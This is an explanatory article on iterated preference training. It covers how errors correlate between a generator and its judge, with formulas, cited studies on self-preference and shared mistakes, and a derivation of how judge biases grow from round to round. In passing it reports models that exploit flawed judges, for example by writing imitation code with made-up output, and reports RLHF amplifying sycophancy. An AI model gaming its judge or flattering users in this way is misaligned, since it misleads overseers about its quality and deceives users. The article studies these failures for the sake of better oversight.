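# Error correlation between generator and judge in iterated preference training

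## What happens in a round of iterated preference training?

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model, in which the model learns from comparisons between answers. By then the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus (pretraining) and to imitate examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning). Comparisons show the model which of two passable answers is better, which imitation gives it little information about. In the classic version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*).

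The generator is the model that writes the answers and is being trained (technical papers usually call it the policy). The judge scores or compares the answers. It can be a reward model, which learns from labelled comparisons to give an answer a numerical score. It can also be a language model with a grading prompt, or the generator itself. Developers often repeat the cycle, and each pass is a round.

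### The steps of one round

1. The developers pick a batch of prompts, either from people or from a model that writes new ones.
2. The generator writes several answers to each prompt, with some randomness so that the answers differ.
3. The judge scores each answer, or says which of two is better.
4. The verdicts become preference pairs: two answers to one prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. If four answers score 4.7, 4.0, 3.3 and 2.7, a common choice is to pair the best with the worst and drop the middle two.
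5. A training algorithm adjusts the generator so that answers like the chosen ones become more likely and answers like the rejected ones less so. The adjusted generator starts the next round.

Some loops skip step 4 and feed the scores directly into reinforcement learning. Either way, the true quality of an answer isn't available during the update, so a mistaken verdict counts as much as a correct one.

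### From verdicts to a changed model

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns two scores into a probability. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_w$ for the chosen answer, $y_l$ for the rejected one and $r$ for the score. Then

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The predicted probability that one answer is preferred depends only on the gap between the two scores. With a gap of 0, either answer is equally likely to win. With a gap of 1, the higher-scoring answer wins about 73% of the time, and with a gap of 2, about 88%. Training a reward model means adjusting its scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that developers often build the reward model from the same fine-tuned model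 that the generator starts from, adding a layer that outputs a single number. A "separate" reward model may therefore be closely related to the generator.

The generator $\pi$ then trains to earn high scores, but with a restraint:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the average score of the generator's answers. The second is the KL penalty, which grows as the generator's distribution of answers moves away from that of a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The optimal generator multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Small differences in score can therefore change the generator a lot. With $\beta = 0.1$, if one answer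 scores 0.1 more than another, its odds against the other rise by a factor of about 2.7.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, reaches the same optimum without a reward model in between. They rearranged the solution above so that the generator's own probabilities stand in for the score, and put the result into the Bradley-Terry formula. For each preference pair the loss is

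$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w) - h(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad h(y) = \log\pi(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

The quantity $h(y)$ measures how much more likely the generator is to write an answer than the reference model is. The loss falls as $h$ for the chosen answer increases relative to $h$ for the rejected one. Pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order get the most weight. DPO removes the reward model from the update, but something still has to decide which answer counts as chosen, so iterated DPO still needs a judge.

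The choice of reference model matters more over several rounds than in one. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the previous round's generator as the reference model, so the penalty limits how far the generator moves in each round but does not directly limit its total distance from the original model.

### One model in both roles

Iterated loops differ mainly in where the judge comes from and what it learns across rounds. In self-rewarding training, the same model generates responses and judges them. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) proposed this method in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They objected that in standard RLHF the reward model stays fixed while the generator improves, so the quality of the original human data limits the whole process.

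They began with a pretrained model, Llama 2 70B, which they call $M_0$, and fine-tuned it on two small sets of examples to produce $M_1$. The first set held 3,200 human-written answers to instructions. Human judgement influences the judge through the second set, which held 1,630 examples of grading. A fine-tuned version of the model wrote the gradings, and the researchers kept those whose ranking of the answers agreed with a human ranking.

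From then on, training used the model's own grades. A fixed chat model wrote new prompts. $M_1$ wrote four answers to each and graded them out of five, with points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. Because the grades varied between attempts, the researchers averaged three. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt formed a preference pair, and prompts where the two scores tied were discarded. Training $M_1$ on 3,964 such pairs with DPO produced $M_2$. $M_2$ then repeated the procedure, and training it on 6,942 new pairs produced $M_3$.

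Here the generator and judge share every parameter, so using the new pairs to train the model to write answers also changes how it grades, though no step in the loop trains grading directly. Yuan and colleagues found that the grading improved too, at least as measured by agreement with human rankings. They guessed that a model that follows instructions better also follows grading instructions better.

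To train the model's judging directly, *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) added a third role, the meta-judge, in which the model compares its own judgements. The researchers had the smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct write seven answers to each prompt and grade each answer eleven times. For each prompt, they took the answer whose grades varied most and had the model compare pairs of its judgements of that answer, choosing the more accurate one each time. They ran each comparison in both orders, because a model may favour whichever text comes first. They used the results to give each judgement an Elo score, the kind of rating used in chess. The highest- and lowest-scoring judgements formed a preference pair, and the researchers used DPO to train the model on these pairs alongside the usual pairs of answers. Only the first two of the four rounds included training on judgements.

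The method also needed a correction for length, since the judge favoured long answers. Wu and colleagues treated answers near the top score as equally good and chose the shortest. They rejected the longest of the answers near the bottom. If the scores for a prompt run from 3 to 5 and the tolerance is 0.3, "near the top" means 4.4 or more and "near the bottom" means 3.6 or less. The researchers had to know about the bias to write this rule. The meta-judge did not remove the bias, and it favoured long judgements itself.

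### A judge retrained on the loop's own verdicts

A judge can be a separate model and still learn from the generator. The Mutual-Taught method of Shi and colleagues alternates between training the two. First, the reward model ranks the generator's answers, and DPO updates the generator. Then the old and new generators answer the same prompts, and the reward model trains on pairs that label the new generator's answer as better. The justification for these labels, which no person checks, is that the generator has just been trained to improve, so its new answers should be better.

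A filter removes the pairs in which the reward model, before retraining, clearly scored the old answer higher than the new one. This catches updates that lowered the reward model's scores, but not those that raised them by exploiting a mistaken preference. In that case, the new answers pass the filter and become training data that confirm the preference. The reward model is therefore retrained on the generator's own answers, with labels that favor the generator's latest changes.

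*J-Zero* (2026) describes a related method in which the judge trains on pairs that the loop itself produces, so that the judge adapts to the current generator. *J-Zero* evaluated the labels by asking an outside model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answer in each pair was better.

### A frozen judge

The simplest way to stop the generator from shaping the judge is to freeze the judge. *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026) does this when training models for many languages. It first trains a judge on 262,834 comparison examples, showing each pair in both orders. It then freezes the judge and optimises the generator against it, with a KL penalty for moving away from the generator's starting point.

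Once the judge is frozen, the generator no longer affects it, so any errors they share date from before the freeze, for instance from a common starting model or similar training data. But the frozen judge goes out of date. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) explain in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* that as the generator trains, its answers come to differ from the ones the reward model learned from, so the reward model has to score a kind of text it wasn't trained on. High scores on such text may be a poor measure of quality.

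### A judge retrained on fresh outside labels

Developers can keep the judge up to date by collecting new labels in every round from a source outside the loop, traditionally people. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) called this "iterated online RLHF". It hypothesized that a better generator would supply more examples from the top of the score range, where the reward model had seen few, and that these would help the reward model tell good answers from very good ones. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a weekly version of this process, in which crowdworkers provide new comparisons for each new model.

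Meta used six rounds for its Llama 3 models, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Annotators compared answers from two different models and rated how strongly they preferred one. Meta trained the reward model on all comparisons collected so far, but for DPO it used mainly the latest batches, which were closest to what the current generator would write.

The generator still influences the judge in this arrangement, but only by determining which answers the judge sees in training. The outside source determines which of those answers the judge learns to prefer. Labels of this kind are one example of an anchor, meaning anything outside the loop that pulls it back. How well they work as an anchor depends on the labellers, who may not be human in experiments. Wolf and colleagues, for example, used a large reward model in place of people, which let them measure exactly how far the smaller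 reward models in the loop diverged from it.

### Noise and bias

All judges make mistakes, and the kind of mistake matters as much as the number. Suppose someone asks how long to boil an egg. One answer gives the right time in a sentence, and another gives a wrong time in four friendly paragraphs. A noisy judge sometimes picks the wrong answer for reasons unrelated to the answers, so it errs the other way on another day or prompt. A biased judge picks the long answer because it is long, and favors the longer answer on the next prompt too.

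The Bradley-Terry formula shows why random errors and bias have different effects. If a good answer should win 80% of comparisons and the judge flips one verdict in five at random, the answer still wins 68%. The preference is weaker but has the same direction, and more data can make up for the loss. Two equally good answers stay at 50% however many verdicts flip at random, but bias changes that percentage. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which concerns human raters whose condition sways their judgement, considers a shift from 50% to 53%. This corresponds to a score gap of 0.12. With $\beta = 0.1$, a generator that fully optimised against it would raise the odds of the favoured answer by a factor of about 3.3. Collecting more comparisons from the same raters would measure the biased preference more precisely without removing the bias.

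In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic errors by adding controlled errors to a perfect checker of arithmetic answers. Moderate random errors slowed training but barely changed final accuracy. When the checker accepted any answer with the word "Certainly", accuracy stalled below its normal level. When the word was "python", accuracy fell almost to zero because the models learned to write imitation code with made-up output. A systematic error that rejected correct answers in one common format only delayed training, because the models learned to avoid that format. These experiments used right-or-wrong rewards rather than preference pairs, so the exact outcomes may not carry over.

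Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* that enough noise made training collapse. They distinguish between the size of a judge's errors, the direction of those errors, and how closely the rewards follow the generator's own confidence.

Length bias is a convenient example because it is easy to measure and hard to remove. In Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding runs, the average answer more than doubled in length between $M_1$ and $M_3$. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) still found length bias in five high-quality reward models, along with biases towards flattery and overconfidence. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most of the tested models favoured longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 favoured concise ones.

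If a generator tends to ramble, the judge may reward or penalise rambling. The egg example also includes a harder case, where the generator and judge have both learned the same wrong boiling time. Zhou (2026) studies this kind of case in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, using a model that answers maths questions, judges its own answers and trains on the verdicts, while a hidden answer key records the correct answers. Any such loop raises the questions of whether the biases shared by generator and judge grow from round to round, and under what conditions the judge's errors stay independent of the generator's.

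## What are correlated errors, and how common are they before training?

Suppose a generator answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 of them wrong. A judge then accepts or rejects each answer. If the judge accepts 20% of the wrong answers, 40 errors get through, or 4% of all questions. If it accepts 80% of them, 160 get through, or 16%. The generator is equally good in both cases, so the difference comes only from how often the judge catches its mistakes.

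Error correlation is the degree to which the judge errs on the same cases as the generator, and in the same direction. A judge without an answer key often has to work out the answer for itself, so one can start by comparing the questions that each model would get wrong. Let $e_G$ be the share of questions that the generator gets wrong, $e_J$ the share that the judge would get wrong if it had to answer them, and $e_{GJ}$ the share that both get wrong. Independent errors would overlap on $e_G e_J$ of the questions. The correlation measures how far the real overlap exceeds this:

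$$\phi = \frac{e_{GJ} - e_G\, e_J}{\sqrt{e_G(1-e_G)\;e_J(1-e_J)}}.$$

If two models each get 20% of the questions wrong and their errors are independent, they would both be wrong on 4% of the questions. If they are both wrong on 16%, the correlation between their errors is 0.75.

The formula leaves out the direction of the errors. If the generator gives three minutes as the time to hard-boil an egg and the judge's own answer is thirty, both are wrong, but the judge rejects the generator's answer and the error goes no further. The error gets through when both models have the same wrong time. Style preferences can match or clash in the same way.

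A high false-positive rate does not prove that the judge's errors are correlated with the generator's, because a judge that accepts almost everything also has a high rate. Wrong answers end up in the training data in both cases, but replacing the judge with an unrelated one that is just as lenient helps only if the errors were correlated.

Most of the evidence below comes from models with fixed weights answering questions with known answers. A few of the experiments train a student model once. None follows a generator and its judge through successive rounds of training, so the results indicate how common shared errors might be at the start of a loop, but not whether they grow as training continues.

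### Why a judge's accuracy is not enough

Three judges grade the same 1,000 answers, of which 800 are right and 200 are wrong. Each judge's verdict is correct 80% of the time.

| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | Errors among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 640 (80%) | 40 (20%) | 80% | 5.9% |
| Lenient | 760 (95%) | 160 (80%) | 80% | 17.4% |
| Accepts everything | 800 (100%) | 200 (100%) | 80% | 20.0% |

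A strict judge errs mostly by rejecting good answers, which wastes data, while a lenient judge errs mostly by approving bad ones. Accuracy combines both kinds of mistake and becomes less informative as the generator improves. For example, a judge that accepts everything is 95% accurate if the generator is right 95% of the time.

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) therefore use verifier gain, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. In the table, the strict judge has a gain of 14.1 percentage points, the lenient judge 2.6, and the judge that accepts everything zero. The gain is the improvement in accuracy one would get by letting the generator retry until the judge accepts an answer. Lu and colleagues tested this with all 144 pairings of 12 models, allowing up to ten attempts per problem, and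 found that the gain calculated from a single round of checking predicted the actual improvement well.

### Measuring how far errors overlap

Two models that agree often may simply both be good. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, give the arithmetic: two independent models with 90% accuracy will both be right on 81% of questions, while two with 50% accuracy will both be right on only 25%. An older measure called error consistency corrects for this. It takes the share of questions on which the models are both right or both wrong ($c_{\text{obs}}$), subtracts the share expected from their accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$, and divides by the largest possible excess:

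$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = a_1 a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2).$$

Suppose two models are both right or both wrong on 90% of questions. $k$ is 0.44 if each model has 90% accuracy, but 0.80 if each has 50% accuracy, because much less agreement is then expected by chance.

Error consistency has the same gap as the correlation above: it treats two different wrong answers as agreement. Goel and colleagues fix this with a measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), written $\kappa_p$. It keeps the form of the equation for $k$ but changes both terms. The observed agreement becomes the probability that the two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities. For a question with options $o$, that is $\sum_o p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$, averaged over all questions. If every question has $n$ options, the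 chance agreement is

$$c^p_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{n-1},$$

where $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. The second term assumes that independent models spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. With four options and $\bar p_1 = \bar p_2 = 0.8$, chance agreement is about 0.65. If the observed agreement is 0.76, $\kappa_p$ is about 0.31. Zero means that the models agree as often as independent models of their accuracy would, and negative values mean that they agree less often than that.

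*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler measure, which is how often two models choose the same wrong option when both answer a question incorrectly.

These measures compare two models' answers without using any verdicts, so they apply equally to a generator and a judge or to two judges in an ensemble. The own-error odds ratio uses a judge's verdicts to compare how readily it accepts its own wrong answers with how readily it accepts other models' wrong answers. The odds of acceptance are the probability of accepting divided by the probability of rejecting. If a judge accepts half of other models' wrong answers, the odds are 1 to 1. With an own-error odds ratio of 4, the odds for its own wrong answers would be 4 to 1, so it would accept 80% of them.

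All of these measures except CAPA's observed agreement require labels for which answers are correct. Those labels are usually missing during training, so one can instead track how closely the rewards follow the generator's confidence.

### Which models make the same mistakes?

Kim and colleagues measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong, using two public leaderboards that publish every model's answer to every question. Hugging Face's leaderboard covered 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and Stanford's Helm covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. On Helm, where each question has three wrong options, pairs of models agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, they agreed 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% by chance. Every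 pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than chance would predict.

Some of this excess probably comes from the questions rather than the models. Exam writers choose wrong options that look plausible, so even unrelated solvers would tend to pick the same ones. If the answer key is wrong, two models that are both right will count as sharing an error. The differences between pairs of models are therefore more informative than the average.

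Kim and colleagues ran regressions on the models' characteristics to explain those differences. On Hugging Face, coming from the same company raised agreement on errors by 6.6 percentage points, and having the same base architecture raised it by 7.6. On Helm, coming from the same company added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered much more. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on errors about 13.5 points more often than two average models, compared with about 5 points more often on Hugging Face.

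In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs, and humans rated some of the same pairs. More accurate models again deviated from the human ratings in more similar ways, but the effect of two models coming from the same company was too small to distinguish from zero.

The fact that two models come from different companies is weak evidence that their errors are independent. On Helm, one model from Google and one from Writer chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated direct relationship between them.

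Goel and colleagues, using their own measure, also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, even after correcting for accuracy. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group, so that copies and close descendants would not drive the result. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. Harder questions explained little of the trend, and the researchers did not establish its cause. The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones.

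### Do judges let through mistakes like their own?

A model seems likely to be a poor judge of another model that shares its errors. Kim and colleagues tested this by using one model's answers as the answer key for the others. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It also underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked their right answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong.

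Real judges read an answer before deciding, which might help them notice a mistake. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without an answer key. They measured similarity separately, on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rated Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B as correct 67% of the time, although the smaller Qwen model scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and the Llama model scored 51%.

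Across all models, a judge's scores correlated strongly with the models' similarity to the judge, at 0.84 on average. But better models tend both to be more similar to a good judge and to deserve higher scores. After controlling for accuracy, the correlations for the nine judges fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, though all remained statistically significant. The weaker correlations were mostly among the larger judges.

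They also trained larger student models on labels from smaller supervisors. Across 12 pairings, the student gained more on tasks where the two had made different mistakes. The correlation between similarity of mistakes and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the gap in accuracy. A supervisor can correct some of the student's mistakes if it doesn't make the same ones. Each student trained on the labels in a single pass, and the supervisor did not judge the student's answers in a loop.

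Lu and colleagues made the most systematic comparison of related and unrelated judges, using 37 models and nine benchmarks that included Sudoku, school and competition maths, and graduate-level science. Each model judged solutions from itself, from other models in its family, and from other families. Gains were smallest when a model judged its own solutions and largest when it judged those from other families. More accurate models were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and other models in their family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families.

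Lu and colleagues measured similarity by turning each solution into a numerical vector and checking how close the solver's and judge's vectors were. The closer they were, the more wrong answers the judge accepted, both within and across model families. The link between similarity and false acceptance also held when they measured similarity by the probability the judge assigned to the solver's text.

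Self-judging may also do poorly partly because some newer models already check their work while solving a problem. Signs of this, such as "let me check", appeared in 96% of solutions from the Qwen3 family and 73% from the DeepSeek family, but in only 1–2% from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Errors that remain after this first check are likely to be ones the model is bad at spotting, so a second check by the same model finds few of them.

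The task also matters. A judge can check a finished Sudoku against the rules without solving it again, but checking a fact takes much the same knowledge as recalling it. Accordingly, judging helped most in maths and logic, and least on factual questions. Even in maths, a model's checks can repeat the mistakes in its solution. In *Cross-Family Symbolic Verification for Contamination-Robust Selective Prediction on LLM Math Reasoning*, Alwani and Wang had one model write both a solution and the assertions that test it. The false acceptance rate was 13.8% overall, rising from 1.4% on the easiest problems to 30.8% on the hardest.

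The strongest evidence that models favour their own errors comes from questions about medical images. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six fairly small open-weight models on five sets of questions, such as where an abnormality lies in a scan. When the models judged their own answers, they accepted 71.0% of the wrong ones. To test whether the models were just lenient, Jin and colleagues had each one judge wrong answers from all six, without saying which model had written them. Their statistical model controlled for judges that accept more answers overall and for generators whose mistakes fool every judge.

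After these adjustments, all six models still accepted their own errors more readily, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. At those ratios, a judge that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would accept between 70% and 90% of its own. Even when the models answered the questions again without seeing their first attempt, they repeated the same or a compatible mistake in 79.0% of cases. Medical images may be an especially hard case, though. In a smaller comparison, five models accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points more often on them than on general images.

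Jin and colleagues also gave the verdicts back to the model as feedback for five turns. Depending on the dataset, between 66.9% and 96.0% of initially wrong answers ended up wrong and accepted. The weights did not change between turns, so this shows that errors persist when a model revises its answers, not that the model learns to make more of them.

A judge's false-positive rate also depends on the generator. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models judge one another's solutions. Judges caught a substantially smaller share of the errors made by stronger generators. A false-positive rate measured on one generator may therefore be too low for a stronger one.

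Using a judge from a different family is not enough if the judge is weak, because a weak judge makes many mistakes even when they are independent of the generator's. *The Self-Verification Cliff* tested how well models pick the best of their own eight attempts at competition maths problems. GPT-5.4-mini produced at least one correct solution on 54.7% of problems but picked a correct one on only 41.9%. The paper found that using a stronger judge from another family improved selection by 3.5 points, while a weaker one made it 2.3 points worse than self-selection.

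### Preferences inherited through training data

A judge can also favour a different model that was trained on the judge's writing. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having large "teacher" models write 30,000 answers each and training small student models on them. Two students with different teachers then competed, and each teacher served as judge.

Their leakage score compares the win rate that a judge gives its own student with the average of the win rates that both judges give that student. If a student wins 60% of the time according to its own teacher and 40% according to the rival teacher, the average is 50% and the score is 20%. The score for a pair of judges is the average over the two students. Li and colleagues varied how closely the teacher and judge were related:

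| Relation between teacher and judge | Average leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher trained on the judge's answers, same instructions reused | 19.3% |
| Teacher trained on the judge's answers, different instructions | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

In the second and third rows, the judge's preferences passed through two generations of models with little loss. The drop within a family is harder to interpret because the judges in the last row, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, are older and weaker than the teachers. Some of the drop may occur because they are worse judges, rather than because they are less closely related. The table has no row for unrelated families.

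All of these figures come from pairing GPT with Gemini models, and from one kind of student. When Li and colleagues paired GPT-4o with Llama 3.3 instead, the score was close to zero for both kinds of student they tested, even though each judge had taught one of the competing students.

When asked to identify their students, the judges did about as well as random guessing. But a small text classifier could tell with 82.4% accuracy which of three teachers a student had learned from, so the students' answers did carry traces of their teachers. A judge can evidently favour familiar writing without identifying the author. In a later version of the experiment, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the GPT–Gemini leakage score from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing their formatting cut it to 9.8%.

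Students picked up much less from a teacher through preference training than through imitation. Students that copied the teacher's answers averaged 23.6%. When the teacher only chose between two of the student's own answers and the student learned from those choices with DPO, the score was 5.2%. The preference setup is closer to a round of iterated training, but the experiment stopped after one pass.

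### Deserved and undeserved self-preference

A judge may prefer its own answer because the answer is better, and early work on self-preference often could not distinguish this from bias. Researchers can do so on maths problems and multiple-choice questions by using an answer key. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) calls self-preference legitimate when the judge's own answer is correct and harmful when it is wrong. Stronger models favoured themselves more, mostly because they were right more often. But when they were wrong, they also tended to prefer their own answers more often than weaker models did, particularly in maths and general knowledge.

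Tasks without an answer key need some other standard of quality. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used a panel of three models from other families. They had Llama-3.1-8B compare its own news summaries with ones by GPT-3.5, and counted a preference for its own summary as unjustified when most of the panel preferred the GPT-3.5 one. They also checked 283 of the panel's decisions by hand. The models on such a panel aren't judging their own summaries, but they may all make the same mistake, because models from different companies often share errors.

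Even with a perfect standard, a judge that prefers its own wrong answer might have preferred any model's wrong answer. Harmful self-preference occurs, by definition, on questions the judge got wrong, and these are often too hard for it. Several of the same researchers tested this the following year in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026). They repeated four earlier studies, then replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and had the judge compare the answers again.

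The swap removed most of the self-preference. Across 37,448 comparisons, 89.6% of it was matched by the judge's preference for other models' wrong answers, and about half of the individual results lost statistical significance. In a typical case, on maths problems it had got wrong, Llama-3.2-3B gave its own answer a 30.6% chance of being the better one and other models' wrong answers a slightly higher chance. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 54.1% chance, 20 percentage points more than it gave to others', though this result rests on only 20 problems. Larger models and the Qwen2.5 family generally kept more of their self-preference after the swap.

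This is good evidence that judges favor their own answers less than earlier studies suggested, but it does not show that their errors are independent of the generator's. The swap only uses questions that the judge got wrong. In self-rewarding training, the generator and judge are the same model, so the questions the generator gets wrong are also the ones its judge has trouble answering. The correction subtracts that overlap, which is a large part of what matters in a training loop. A wrong answer that the judge approves because it could not solve the problem does the same damage as one it approves because it favored its own writing. The amount of damage depends on whether the judge's mistakes are random or consistently lean in the same direction.

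The same distinction may explain why Jin and colleagues found such consistent effects. When a model judges its own errors, they are all on questions it failed, but other models' errors include some on questions it can answer, which are easier for it to catch. The odds ratios from Jin and colleagues may therefore combine shared difficulty with a preference for the model's own answers, while Roytburg and colleagues isolate the preference. The combined figure is more relevant to a training loop.

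Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, instead compared answers of equal quality. Two outside models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored answers from 20 models to 100 everyday prompts. Answers within a quarter point of each other on a ten-point scale counted as equal. Each of the 20 models then judged pairs containing its own answer, in both orders, and Yang and colleagues counted how often it chose its own answer both times. They then subtracted how often it chose a designated answer both times in pairs where neither answer was its own. This subtraction is meant to remove the effect of general preferences, such as a preference for long answers.

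Self-preference varies in direction between language models. Eight judges favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them, and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat had the strongest self-preference, choosing its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 disfavoured its own answers most, choosing them in 19.3% of pairs, against a baseline of 42.2%.

Individual scores can be misleading. The two outside models agreed only moderately (a rank correlation of 0.66), and any bias they share affects which answers count as equal. If both overrate a model's style, its answers will be paired with better ones, and the model will appear biased against itself even if it judges fairly. Some of the low scores also reflect judges that chose mostly by the order of the answers. Llama-3.2-3B scored as neutral because it almost never chose the same answer in both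 orders, regardless of which model had written it.

Disfavouring its own answers does not make a model a safe judge of itself either, because the model could dislike its own style and still accept its own factual errors. Most prompts in this experiment asked for writing, explanations or practical advice, and the paired answers were about equally good, so the choice between them was largely a matter of taste.

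## Why would a shared error grow from round to round?

If a judge slightly overrates answers that contain a bulleted list, one round of training makes lists more common. Whether the next round makes them even more common depends on how the update changes the generator and whether the judge changes with it.

The first part follows from the KL-penalised objective alone. Here $\lambda$ is the coefficient of the KL penalty, written $\beta$ in the earlier formulas, because papers on this subject use $\beta$ both for that coefficient and for its inverse.

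### What one update does to an error

Take a single prompt. Let $\pi_t$ be the generator at the start of round $t$, which also serves as the reference model, and let $r(y)$ be the judge's score for answer $y$. If training reaches the optimum given earlier, the new generator is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) = \frac{\pi_t(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}\big[e^{r/\lambda}\big].$$

Now let $f(y)$ be any measurable feature of an answer, such as its length or its number of false statements. Multiplying both sides by $f$ and adding up over all answers gives the new average of $f$. Subtracting the old average leaves

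$$\mathbb{E}_{t+1}[f] - \mathbb{E}_t[f] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_t\big(f,\,e^{r/\lambda}\big)}{Z} \;\approx\; \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_t(f,r)}{\lambda}.$$

The covariance is positive if answers with more of the feature tend to score higher. The approximation holds when differences in score are small compared with $\lambda$. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives both versions for the case where $f$ marks answers that agree with a user's false belief. Such answers become more common if they score well among the answers the generator currently writes, even if nobody intended to reward them.

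For a feature that an answer either has or lacks, the covariance equals $p(1-p)$ times the gap in average score between answers with and without it, where $p$ is the share of answers that have it. With $\lambda = 1$ and a gap of 0.1, a feature found in half of all answers gains 2.5 percentage points in a round, while one found in 5% gains about 0.5. A rare feature therefore spreads slowly at first, speeds up, and slows again when nearly every answer has it.

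Average scores can mislead when the update is large, because the exponential gives much more weight to the highest scores. Shapira and colleagues show that a few flattering answers with very high scores can increase flattery even if flattering answers score worse on average. Picking the best of several answers has a similar effect, so the problem also applies to loops that use the top-scoring answer as the chosen answer.

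To see what happens to the judge's mistakes, split its score into true quality $q$ and error $e$, so that $r = q + e$. Here $e$ leaves out noise that varies between readings of the same answer. Setting $f = e$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{t+1}[e] - \mathbb{E}_t[e] \;\approx\; \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_t(e,q) + \mathrm{Var}_t(e)}{\lambda}.$$

If the judge's error is unrelated to quality, their covariance is zero, but training still raises the average error whenever the error varies between answers. Quality rises too, by $\mathrm{Var}_t(q)/\lambda$. If the variance of quality is 1 and the variance of the error is 0.25, a fifth of the increase in score is error.

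With a frozen judge, whether the error keeps growing depends on the reference model. If each round uses the previous generator as the reference, the error grows every round, because $T$ rounds multiply each answer's original probability by $e^{Tr/\lambda}$ before rescaling, the same as one round with a penalty $T$ times weaker. If the original model stays the reference, every round has the same optimum, so once a generator reaches it in the first round, the error grows further only if the judge changes.

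### What happens to a second judge's errors

A developer might bring in a second judge, with score $q + e'$, to check on the first. It takes no part in training, but the same formula applies to its error:

$$\mathbb{E}_{t+1}[e'] - \mathbb{E}_t[e'] \;\approx\; \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_t(e',q) + \mathrm{Cov}_t(e',e)}{\lambda}.$$

Unless the two terms happen to cancel, the second judge's error $e'$ stays constant only if it is uncorrelated with both quality and the first judge's error. If both judges overrate lists, both judges' scores will rise as lists become more common. If the second judge overrates the best answers, its error will grow as the answers improve, even if it shares no errors with the first judge.

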